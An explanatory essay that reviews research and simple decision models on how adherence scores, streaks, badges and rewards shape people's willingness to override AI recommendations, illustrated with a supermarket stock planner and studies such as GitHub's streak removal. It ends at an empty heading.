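# How scores, streaks and progress reports affect people's willingness to override AI

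## How a score can change the decision to override an AI

Many AI systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Often the same software, or the employer that bought it, also shows the person a score, streak or rank based on their own conduct. Suppose a supermarket's ordering software suggests forty crates of strawberries for Saturday, and the stock planner doubts that figure because rain seems likely. Working out a better one would take ten minutes with the forecast and last year's sales. Changing the order would also lower the percentage of suggestions the planner has accepted this month, which both the planner and the regional manager can see. The planner now has to consider that percentage when deciding on the order, although it has no bearing on how many crates the shop will sell.

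### Terms

To override an AI system is to reject, change or interrupt what it suggests or is doing. The European Union's AI Act uses the word similarly. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Adherence means following a suggestion. Some researchers call this compliance, which can also mean obeying the law.

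People over-rely on an AI when they accept a suggestion that is worse than their own judgment, and under-rely on it when they reject one that is better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley drew a similar contrast in 1997 between what they called misuse and disuse.

Experimenters often apply a simpler test, described in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), in which accepting incorrect advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. These errors are easy to count when the correct answers are known, but the test judges a decision by how it happened to turn out. Suppose the ordering software is right about 75% of the time and the planner, after checking, is right about 90% of the time. A planner who accepts everything passes the test on about three orders in four,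 but would get more orders right by checking. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the simple test leads to contradictions. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and call it excessive when it exceeds that of a rational decision-maker with the same information.

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. In a review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe it as a tendency to favour automated recommendations over one's own judgment even when better information contradicts them. It produces errors of commission, where someone acts on a bad suggestion without checking it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance*,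 definitions across disciplines agree that over-reliance is typically unintentional. However, a score can make it deliberate. For example, a planner who leaves the strawberry order alone to protect a percentage may have no automation bias.

These numbers measure different things. An adherence metric, such as the planner's acceptance percentage, rises when the person follows the AI or falls when they override it. A usage metric, such as how often the planner opens the ordering assistant, measures how much someone uses the tool, whatever the result. An outcome metric, such as how much fruit the shop threw away, measures how well the decision turned out, whoever was right.

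Only the adherence metric directly penalizes an override. A usage metric can rise while the person ignores every answer. This happened in part at a Chinese medical-device company studied in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The company required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant 200 queries a month, showed them a running count, and threatened fines for repeatedly missing the target. About 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. In branches that lowered the target to 100, query volume fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Sales staff in those branches sold 7% more. The logs recorded what employees asked but not whether they took the advice, so the study is evidence more about wasted effort than about overrides.

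### The acceptance threshold

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) modelled the decision as a choice between accepting the AI's recommendation and solving the task oneself. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) used this framework to explain why people over-rely on AI, then tested a remedy on 180 participants.

In their version a correct result brings the person a reward γ and a wrong one a penalty β. Judging independently costs effort worth λ. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, and P_H the probability that the person will be right after doing the work. The expected values are:

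Accept: γP_AI − β(1 − P_AI) = (γ + β)P_AI − β

Judge independently: γP_H − β(1 − P_H) − λ = (γ + β)P_H − β − λ

A person who picks the higher value accepts when the first is at least as large as the second. The −β cancels, and dividing by γ + β gives

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the lowest accuracy at which a person accepts the AI's answer. Because overriding the AI always takes some effort, the threshold lies below P_H. A person will therefore follow an AI whose accuracy falls between the two, even though they know it is less accurate than they are. Holstein and colleagues conclude that over-reliance can arise "even under perfect information". The gap narrows when overriding takes little effort or when the result matters a lot.

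In this formula, the stakes are what the person deciding could gain or lose. If the planner's pay does not depend on spoiled fruit, γ and β may be small even when the shop's loss is large.

### Adding a score

Holstein and colleagues' model contains no score. An extension, which is not in their paper, needs one more term. Let s be what the person feels they lose when an override lowers the metric, in the same units as γ, β and λ. The metric falls whether the override proves right or wrong, so s simply joins the cost of effort:

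P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ + s)/(γ + β)

This example uses invented values: γ + β = 2, P_H = 0.90, λ = 0.10, and an AI that is right 75% of the time.

| Situation | Score loss s | Acceptance threshold | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0 | 0.90 − 0.10/2 = 0.85 | Overrides |
| Score that drops with each override | 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40/2 = 0.70 | Follows the AI |
| 60-day streak, valued at 0.01 a day | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.70/2 = 0.55 | Follows the AI |

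With either metric in place, a person who follows the software gives up 15 percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.30, and saves 0.10 in effort. That is a net loss of 0.20, so the person will follow the software if overriding it would lower their score by 0.20 or more. A streak worth 0.01 a day reaches that value on day 20. A planner who overrides the software with a 19-day streak would therefore follow it one day later, even if their doubts about the strawberries hadn't changed. Once the streak breaks, the planner has almost nothing left to protect, and the threshold returns to about 0.85.

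Higher stakes shrink the effect. If γ + β were 20 instead of 2, a score loss of 0.30 would move the threshold only from 0.895 to 0.88.

The closest published equivalent of s is in McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their main model adds a penalty when a person departs from a recommendation and is wrong, as when a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have jailed and the defendant commits a crime. They attribute this penalty to audits, blame, and loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They also consider a flat penalty for any departure, right or wrong, and note that it fits cases where a designer imposes the penalty. An adherence metric is one such case. Someone who fears only blame can safely override advice they know is wrong, but under a flat penalty they may follow it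 anyway. In the worked example, that would take a score loss of 1.70 or a streak of 170 days. The streak figure assumes that people value each day of a streak equally, which is doubtful.

People can feel pressure not to override an AI even where nobody keeps score. A worker in the interview study *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said of an AI recommendation that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Where a workplace measures adherence and finds it high, much of that adherence may therefore come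 from managers' pressure rather than the metric.

Targets can also work through λ. In Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, performance targets prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed notices without proper review. This could happen without any penalty for overrides, because checking one notice left less time for the next.

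A metric that rewards overriding makes s negative. *Nonslop* (2026) describes a small writing game that offered players AI word suggestions and penalised them for using any. Players used none in nearly three quarters of submissions. The study leaves the comparison of different incentives to future work, so it does not show how much of this restraint the penalty produced. In the worked example, a reward of 0.10 for each override would offset the effort and raise the threshold to 0.90, the person's own accuracy. A larger reward would lead to under-reliance. Holstein and colleagues propose rewarding only independent answers that prove correct. The bonus needed to offset the effort is then λ/P_H, about 0.11 here, which is slightly more than the effort because the person does not always earn it.

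### Other routes

Besides making overrides less attractive, a metric may change a person's estimate of P_AI by giving them information about how reliable the AI is. For example, a planner who learns from an outcome metric that eight of the last ten overrides left the shelves empty has good reason to trust the software more. An acceptance percentage gives no information about the AI's reliability, although a planner might still read a falling percentage as a sign of bad judgment.

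Guo and colleagues distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions. A planner could use a running total to correct the first error, but not to tell whether today's suggestion is a bad one.

People have to notice a problem with an AI's suggestion before they can weigh whether to override it. Romeo and Conti report that workload and time pressure draw attention away from checking, and that people trust a system more readily when its work is hard to verify. Having to keep up a score could add to that workload, while a display that marked doubtful suggestions might reduce it.

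Being compared with others, or simply being watched, can also affect whether people override an AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on the online labour platform Upwork to categorise blurred images. They chose an answer, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. An evaluator, whose ratings affected who got further work, saw either just each freelancer's accuracy or both their accuracy and how often they had switched. Freelancers whose switching was visible switched 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the others, and were less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%).

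These workers relied less on the AI, which made them less accurate, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to look only for future accuracy. In a follow-up exercise, many of them chose to advertise confidence in their own judgment, which suggests they feared the number would make them seem to lack it. Almog's model also allows for the opposite case, in which people who expect onlookers to reward reliance follow the AI even when their own answer is more likely to be right. The experiment did not test this, but it might well happen in a firm whose managers praise AI use.

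Finally, a metric may change what the person wants. An outside reward can weaken intrinsic motivation (the wish to do the job well for its own sake), an effect psychologists call crowding out. Or the person may adopt the score as their goal in place of a richer one, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Either change would alter γ, β and s themselves, and switching off the display might not restore the old threshold.

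### What the model leaves out

People have at least one option beyond the two in the model. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they can also verify the AI's answer, sometimes with the help of an explanation, instead of solving the task from scratch. When verifying takes much less effort than solving, people have less reason to accept the answer unchecked, so an adherence metric must be worth more to them before it changes their choice.

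Bansal and colleagues also assume that the person is rational, takes the AI's stated confidence at face value and is equally accurate on every task, but a real planner may know far more about strawberries than about batteries. Holstein and colleagues concede that effort and human accuracy are hard to observe and vary from person to person. The same is true of s.

The extension also simplifies by subtracting s whenever the person sets the suggestion aside. This suits a counter that resets as soon as someone takes control, but the planner's software would lower the percentage only if the final order differed from the suggested one, and checking often ends in agreement. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the person 90%, their answers can differ in at most 35% of cases, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ. Before checking, the expected loss from a 0.30 score penalty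 is therefore at most 0.105. That lowers the threshold only to about 0.80, so the planner checks after all. For the 60-day streak, the expected loss is up to 0.21, which would lower the threshold to 0.745, barely low enough for the planner to follow the AI unchecked.

Once a planner has finished checking, the effort of checking no longer affects the decision. If they still disagree with the software, their choice depends on how much more likely their own answer is to be right than the software's. With s = 0.30 and γ + β = 2, they will override only if that difference exceeds 15 percentage points. A planner who puts the odds at 60 to 40 in their own favour will override, while one who puts them at 55 to 45 will leave the forty crates as they are.

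## Experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation

Psychologists have argued since 1971 about whether outside rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. This matters for oversight because an employer can rarely see whether someone checked an AI's suggestion before accepting it. If a stock planner accepts a suggestion of forty crates, the record looks the same whether they studied the forecast for ten minutes or only glanced at the number. Much of the checking therefore depends on people wanting to do it.

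### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

Behaviourism, the leading school of psychology in the 1960s, held that people do more of whatever earns a reward and gradually return to their old level once the reward stops. Edward Deci predicted that if people were paid for an activity they already enjoyed, they would do it less than before once the pay stopped. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the three experiments he published in 1971.

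In the first experiment, 24 students spent three sessions on different days fitting blocks together into pictured shapes. Midway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, telling them they could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked. An observer secretly timed how long they worked on the puzzles. One group earned $1 per solved puzzle in the second session and was then told there wasn't enough money to pay them in the third. From the first session to the third, the time this group spent on puzzles during the break fell more than it did for students who were never told about payment, but the difference was marginally significant.

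Deci then went to a college newspaper, where he paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks and paid another team nothing. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster while the paid team barely improved. In the last experiment he used praise instead of money. Students who were told they were doing well stayed interested, while the comparison group's interest declined. Ryan and colleagues, who belong to the school of research that grew out of this work, concede that a top journal would probably reject such small samples and "relatively shaky findings" today.

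Lepper, Greene and Nisbett obtained a clearer result in 1973 with 51 nursery-school children who had already shown that they liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got nothing. During free play one to two weeks later, children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their time with the pens, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise. Judges also rated the pictures drawn for the certificate as worse, so some of the harm appeared while the children were still drawing for it. Because the certificate had no cash value, it resembles a digital badge more closely than Deci's dollars do.

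Deci's explanation is known as cognitive evaluation theory. A reward can make people feel that they are acting for someone else's reasons, which weakens intrinsic motivation. It can also show them that they are good at something, which strengthens it. In follow-up experiments in 1972, students who were paid just for turning up kept their interest, presumably because the money did not steer what they did. The theory implies that two displays of the same planner's record could have opposite effects. "Accepted 91% this month, target 95%" mostly puts pressure on the planner, while a note that last week's changes to the fruit order cut waste by a fifth mostly shows the planner's skill.

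### Fines and small payments

Psychologists usually look for crowding out after the reward has been removed. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013), economists use the term more broadly, for any case in which a reward reduces a behaviour or a penalty increases it, including while the incentive is in force. The economists' evidence is therefore closer to a workplace where scoring never stops.

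In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. After the first four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. These centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

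Gneezy and Rustichini emphasize what parents learned from the fine more than the popular explanation, which is that it turned a duty to the teachers into a service parents could buy. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared that coming late too often would lead to something serious, such as losing the child's place. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and cancelling it did not bring back the old worry. An override penalty could conceivably work the same way. A planner who does not know how the regional manager regards overrides may hold back, then override more freely after learning that each one loses them half a point.

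Fines have reduced lateness elsewhere. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 after the town introduced a penalty. The town had consulted parents and told them about the trouble that lateness caused staff. It also scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the family's income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen. But the town applied the scheme to all 32 centres, so there was no comparison group and no way to tell which feature mattered.

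Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey and found that fines reduced the lateness they expected. This casts some doubt on the original result, although people may misjudge how they would behave as tired parents at pickup time.

Small payments can backfire too. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students a 50-question reasoning test and varied what they earned for each correct answer, on top of a fixed fee. They also sent 90 school pupils out in pairs to collect for charity, and promised some of them a share of the money they collected.

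| Payment | Average result |
|---|---|
| Test: nothing per answer | 28.4 correct |
| Test: 0.1 shekel per answer | 23.1 correct |
| Test: 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 correct |
| Test: 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 correct |
| Charity: no share | 239 shekels per pair |
| Charity: 1% share | 154 shekels per pair |
| Charity: 10% share | 219 shekels per pair |

Both drops at the lowest rate of pay were significant only at the 10% level. Much of the drop in test scores came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who earned nothing per answer, and the difference in scores was no longer significant once the researchers excluded these students. Managers might easily miss such an effect. Of another 53 students who could give up a tenth of a shekel per correct answer to pay the person taking the test, 46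 did so.

### The dispute over the evidence

By the mid-1990s psychologists had run about a hundred experiments on rewards and interest, and two groups drew opposite conclusions from them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled these studies in 1994 and found that rewards harmed interest only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task, however well they did it. They defended that analysis in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), calling such circumstances "easily avoided".

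Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. They measured how much time people freely spent on a task afterwards, and expressed the difference between rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations.

| Reward | Effect on time freely spent on the task |
|---|---|
| Expected reward for taking part | −0.40 |
| Expected reward for finishing | −0.36 |
| Expected reward for doing well | −0.28 |
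| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

A value of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less time on the task than roughly 65% of unrewarded people. Self-reported interest fell less.

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) blamed the disagreement on serious flaws in Cameron and Pierce's analysis. Cameron's group produced another analysis that year. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied that it seemed to contain the same kinds of error.

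Promberger and Marteau, who took no part in the dispute between Cameron's and Deci's groups, attribute much of it to which studies were included. Cameron's group included dull tasks, where rewards do no harm and sometimes help. Deci's group objected that the research had always been about interesting ones. If so, the two sides disagree less about what rewards do than about which tasks matter, and a planner's attitude to checking becomes important. Rewarding checks could reduce the interest of a planner who enjoys outguessing the software, but may have only benefits for one who finds checking a chore.

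Health habits are a useful comparison because most people value them without much enjoying them. Promberger and Marteau cite a review of 19 trials that paid people to quit smoking. More people quit while the payments lasted, and afterwards the paid groups did no worse than the others. In the wider literature, they find that rewards crowd out intrinsic motivation mainly in simple tasks that people already do willingly, and in more complex situations where the parties' interests conflict, as they may between employer and employee. Overseeing an AI at work could be one of these situations, for example when an employer wants suggestions accepted quickly and the worker wants to judge them correctly.

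Most of these experiments measured whether people carried on with a task rather than how well they did it. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled performance results from 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. Intrinsic motivation had a correlation with performance of 0.21 to 0.45, and it remained important whether or not people had incentives. It predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when incentives depended directly on performance.

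These correlations cannot show what causes what, and Cerasoli and colleagues accept that doing well may also make people more motivated. Still, an employer who rewards speed might increase the quantity of orders processed in an hour without improving the quality of the planner's decisions, such as whether forty crates is the right order.

### Rewards as signals

The Haifa parents may have drawn a conclusion from the fact that the centre chose to fine them. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a general model on a similar idea in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003). A manager knows more than a worker about how unpleasant a task is, and the worker tries to infer this from the reward on offer. In simplified form, the worker makes the effort if

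θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | b]

Here θ is the chance that the effort succeeds, V is what success is worth to the worker, and b is the bonus for success. E[c | b] is the cost of effort the worker expects when offered b. A larger bonus raises the left-hand side. But managers have more reason to offer large bonuses for dull tasks, so a larger bonus also raises the right-hand side.

In an invented example, θ = 0.5 and V = 4, so checking an order brings an expected benefit of 2. A new planner who guesses that checking costs 1.5 will do it, with a margin of 0.5. The manager then offers a bonus of 3 for each correct order, which raises the expected benefit to 3.5. The planner infers from the bonus that checking is worse than it looked and raises the estimated cost to 2.5. They still check, but the margin is 1.0 instead of the 2.0 it would have been had their estimate stayed the same. When the bonus ends, the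 benefit falls back to 2 while the estimated cost stays at 2.5, so the planner stops checking.

A manager who knew all this might prefer to keep quiet and pay nothing, but in the full model workers also have some evidence of their own about the task. If it is dull, many of them will suspect so anyway, and the manager has to pay to get it done.

In another version of the model, the manager knows more about the worker's ability than the worker does. Managers offer larger bonuses to workers they doubt, so the worker reads the bonus as a lack of trust and lowers their estimate of their own ability, θ. Both versions fit Deci's result without assuming any special dislike of being controlled. Payment encourages effort while it lasts but discourages it afterwards, because the worker still believes the bad news that the payment conveyed.

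The model applies only when the manager knows something that the worker does not. A planner who has checked orders for ten years already knows how tedious the work is, and nobody can infer anything about one person from a bonus paid to everyone under company policy. But if a firm installs new ordering software and sets a target for accepting its suggestions, staff may suppose that management has seen evidence that it works, or that nobody would follow it without a target. The first belief would make them more willing to accept a suggestion unchecked, and the second would make them less willing.

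### Points, badges and leaderboards

Points on a screen are free to give and can't be spent, so they might do more harm than good, like the tenth of a shekel, or they might work like praise. Experiments on gamification, the use of game elements such as points and badges outside games, have produced both kinds of result.

Hanus and Fox (2015), in *Assessing the Effects of Gamification in the Classroom*, compared two university classes over a semester. Both followed the same curriculum, but one also had badges and a leaderboard. Students in that class became less motivated and less satisfied over time than the others, while the badges were still in use. They also scored lower in the final exam, and the difference was linked to their lower intrinsic motivation. Because the study had only one class in each condition, other differences between the classes could have contributed to the results.

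Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) ran a better-controlled test in *Towards Understanding the Effects of Individual Gamification Elements on Intrinsic Motivation and Performance*. They asked 273 people to write descriptive tags for images online, and gave each person points, levels, a leaderboard or no game element. People with a game element produced more tags, especially those with levels or a leaderboard, but the tags were no better and the participants' intrinsic motivation did not change. The researchers concluded that the elements had acted as outside incentives that increased only quantity, which is consistent with Cerasoli and colleagues' results. However, the task was short, so a gradual decline in motivation like the one Hanus and Fox reported would have had little time to appear.

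Later meta-analyses are more favourable to gamification. Sailer and Homner (2020), in *The Gamification of Learning*, found an average gain of 0.36 standard deviations in motivation, although it was less stable among the more rigorous studies. Li, Hew and Du (2024) found a gain of about 0.26 in students' intrinsic motivation specifically. These averages are evidence against the idea that points generally destroy interest.

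Studies of gamified courses provide less evidence about the effects of points for accepting an AI's suggestions. Courses often combine points with stories, teamwork or quick feedback, any of which could explain the gain, and researchers usually question students while the game is still running. Course badges also tend to reward what students came to learn, which gives students evidence of their skill, whereas a planner who earns points for agreeing with the software gets no comparable evidence of being good at ordering fruit.

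### Interest after working with generative AI

AI may affect people's interest in their work even without scores. *Human-generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing and brainstorming, some with a generative AI tool and some without, and then did a different task alone.

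The AI tool improved the work people did with it, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task. People who switched from working with AI to working alone felt more in control but also more bored and less intrinsically motivated. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, the researchers reported that motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by an average of 20%. They suggested that the AI had taken over the more engaging parts of the work.

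The experiments measured interest in a new task, not willingness to check the AI's output. But checking an order from scratch also means switching from assisted to unassisted work, and a planner might find it duller after a morning of ready-made answers. If a firm introduces an AI tool and an adherence metric in the same month and checking then declines, part of the decline could be due to the tool rather than the metric.

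### Value capture

People can also remain highly motivated while their goal changes. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes someone whose values are rich and hard to put into words. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, which comes to dominate their decisions. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count. An academic who entered a field out of curiosity may come to care mostly about journal rankings.

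In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems are enjoyable in games but deadening in institutions. He argues that players take up a game's goal temporarily because they enjoy the struggle, and they can drop it when the game ends or choose another game. Employees can rarely do this with a performance metric. Large institutions also need numbers that people can understand without having seen the work, so they favour things that are easy to count everywhere over things that take local knowledge to judge. For example, a regional manager can use the planner's acceptance percentage to compare fifty shops without knowing anything about strawberries or the weather.

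Crowding out would make the planner care less about the order. Value capture could leave them caring as much as before, but about the percentage. A planner who has lost interest accepts the forty crates indifferently, while one whose values have been captured accepts them and feels that the day has gone well. Both differ somewhat from a planner who protects the percentage only for a bonus and knows that it has little to do with fruit.

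The three planners would probably behave differently if the score display were removed. The planner who wanted only the bonus would go back to overriding doubtful suggestions. The one who had lost interest would check less than before the score was introduced. The one who had come to care about the score itself might start keeping a private tally.

Nguyen argues mainly from cases and from other scholars' studies of institutions, so he doesn't estimate how often value capture happens. Observers also can't easily tell whether someone has adopted a metric as their own goal or is only playing along. And a simple metric is sometimes a better guide than a person's own judgment. A planner who is proud of their feel for the weather may learn from the waste figures that the software does better on rainy Saturdays, and would be wise to care about those figures. Nguyen accepts that metrics can be useful,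 but he objects to letting an institution's metric determine what a person cares about when nobody designed it to fit that person's work or life.

### Predictions for oversight

In the classic experiments, people lost interest in the activity that had earned the reward. The direct counterpart in AI oversight is a scheme that pays people to check an AI's suggestions. If people were already keen to check, crowding-out theory predicts that they will check less after the payments stop than if they had never been paid. Judging by Deci, Koestner and Ryan's averages, a bonus for good checking should do somewhat less damage than a bonus for any checking at all. Feedback that shows people what their checks achieved might even strengthen their wish to check.

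An adherence metric rewards planners for agreeing with the AI, which often means skipping the check. None of the classic experiments paid people to leave out the interesting part of a task, so predicting the metric's effect from them requires an extra inference. Planners might come to see ordering as something they do for the regional manager's reasons rather than their own, and care less about whether the fruit sells. In the acceptance-threshold model, this would lower the stakes for them and make them more willing to accept a weak suggestion unchecked.

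Deci measured how many minutes people spent on the task after payment had stopped, and never disputed that a reward can drive behaviour while it lasts. While a score is in use, people's decisions show only the combined effect of the score and whatever interest they have left. Suppose planners accept 70% of an AI's suggestions before their firm introduces an acceptance score and 90% afterwards. The rise could come entirely from planners protecting their scores, with their interest in checking the suggestions intact. The experiments with small payments and daycare fines do show that an incentive can backfire while it is in force, but neither measured intrinsic motivation directly.

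Employers seldom remove a score, so researchers took an interest in what programmers did after the code-hosting site GitHub removed its streaks. A firm could run its own test by showing the score in some shops but not others, withdrawing it after a few months, and recording throughout how often planners open the forecast before they decide. It could also slip in a few plainly wrong suggestions. If, after the withdrawal, planners who once had the score miss more of these errors than colleagues who never saw it, the score has done lasting harm. The firm would still have to ask those planners whether they had stopped caring about the orders or still cared about the percentage.

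## GitHub's streak counter and regulators' tests of trading apps

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Until May 2016, each member's profile page showed how many days in a row they had contributed and their longest such run. Anyone could see both numbers, including prospective employers. On 19 May GitHub removed the numbers without warning, which let researchers compare how programmers worked with and without a public streak.

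No AI made suggestions to these programmers or to the people in the other studies described here, so the studies show how game elements affect people's choices when trust in a machine is not a factor.

### Before and after the counters

Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the daily streaks of 433,138 programmers from more than 290 million contributions, which could be saved changes to code, proposed changes or reports of problems. They excluded automated accounts and people whose location they could not infer, because a streak depends on when midnight falls. They treated the streak counter's removal as a natural experiment, meaning a sudden change that researchers did not arrange but can use as a test.

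| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went on past 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Contributions made at weekends, all programmers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Contributions made at weekends, programmers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |

The first row compares streaks that began on Mondays in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those from the same weeks of 2017. It may understate the change, because streaks that began in mid-February 2016 or later could pass 100 days only after GitHub removed the counter. The other rows compare the year before the removal with the year after.

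Most people's streaks hardly changed after GitHub removed the counter. Streaks that began on a Monday lasted between 2.2 and 2.4 days on average, both in the five weeks before the removal and in the five weeks after. The counter seems to have mattered mainly to a minority with long streaks. But even in that minority, people with streaks of more than 200 days did not react straight away. If each extra day made a streak more valuable, as in the example of the 60-day streak, they should have lost the most when the counter disappeared. Perhaps daily coding had become a habit for them, or they would have coded every day anyway.

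The days with only one contribution are the best evidence that some people were working to keep their streaks going. One small change a day was enough to do that, and single-contribution days were most common towards the end of long streaks, where they made up over 40% of days before GitHub removed the counter and about 36% afterwards. Moldon and colleagues doubt that these contributions were much use, but they did not examine the quality of the code.

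The evidence on weekend work is weaker. The researchers estimated how much the weekend share fell at the date of the change, using only the weeks around it. The estimated fall was 9.9 percentage points with one week on each side, 3.7 with two and 2.4 with three. It almost vanishes over a year, which suggests a brief dip. Memorial Day weekend, a US public holiday, began nine days after the change and may account for some of the dip. When the researchers repeated the two-week test with invented dates, no date before the real one gave such a large fall, but some in September and October gave similar ones.

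About 1,600 of the programmers had copied a template for a challenge to write code 100 days in a row. Many gave up their streaks within days after GitHub removed the streak counter. Others carried on and stopped almost exactly at day 100, perhaps because the template included a journal where they could keep count. They resemble the planner who keeps a private tally after the score display is gone, except that they had chosen the goal themselves.

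Programmers may also have been trying to match their friends' streaks. Just before the change, 38.6% of people who had ever managed an eight-day streak had a mutual follower who had done so too. A year later the figure was 26.5%, but it counted only streaks from the previous 12 months, so there were fewer to match. The proportion expected by chance also fell, from 17.9% to 14.0%.

### What else could explain the change

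GitHub removed the counters for everyone on the same day, so the study has no comparison group of programmers who kept them. Anything else that changed in May 2016 could have contributed to the results. GitHub's blog post that day was titled "More contributions on your profile", which suggests that the company also changed other parts of the page.

GitHub still showed a coloured calendar of each person's activity over the past year, so visitors could see the gaps. The study therefore measures the effect of removing the streak counter while leaving the public record in place. Removing both might have had a larger effect.

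The data show little sign of crowding out. If the streaks had weakened people's interest in programming, contributions might have fallen after GitHub removed the counters. Instead, the weekend figures imply that total contributions were about 8% higher in the year after the removal than in the year before. But some people in the sample joined GitHub only later, and nobody knows how much the others would have contributed if they had never seen a counter.

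### Badges on Stack Overflow

A streak gives people a reason to act every day, while a badge for reaching a fixed total matters most when they are close to it. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, studied this on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the results. Their model assumes that each member has a preferred mix of activities, p, and can choose a different mix, x, to earn a badge sooner. In simplified form, the value of a member's position is

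U(now) = B + θ·E[U(next)] − g(x, p)

B is the value of the badges already won, θ is the chance that the member stays on the site for another action, and g is the penalty for departing from the preferred mix, p. A distant badge adds little to U(next), because the member may well leave before earning it. As the badge gets closer, each action towards it is worth more, so the member departs further from p. Once they have the badge, they have no reason to depart from p.

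The records from 2008 to 2010 looked much like this. Members earned the "Electorate" badge by voting on 600 questions, and they could see how many votes they still needed. In the weeks before they reached the total, they voted on more questions and somewhat fewer answers. Their voting fell back almost immediately after that.

Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, showed that part of this rise can be a statistical illusion. If a member votes 60 times on some days and never on others, their 600th vote, which earns the badge, must fall on a busy day. When researchers line up the records by the day each member won the badge, voting will peak on that day even if nobody cared about winning.

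They then fitted a model that let members respond differently to a badge, using data on 6,916 people who earned the same one between 2017 and 2019. About 20% voted much more as they approached the badge, and most of these nearly stopped voting after earning it. More than 40% showed no reaction. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) likewise found that the effect of badges on Stack Overflow depended on the type of user.

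A small change in an average can therefore reflect a strong effect on a few people. Suppose an acceptance badge leads one in five planners to accept 95% of the software's suggestions instead of 70%, while the rest ignore the badge. The firm's average acceptance rate rises only from 70% to 75%, but a fifth of its shops now have a planner who hardly ever overrides the software.

### Broken streaks

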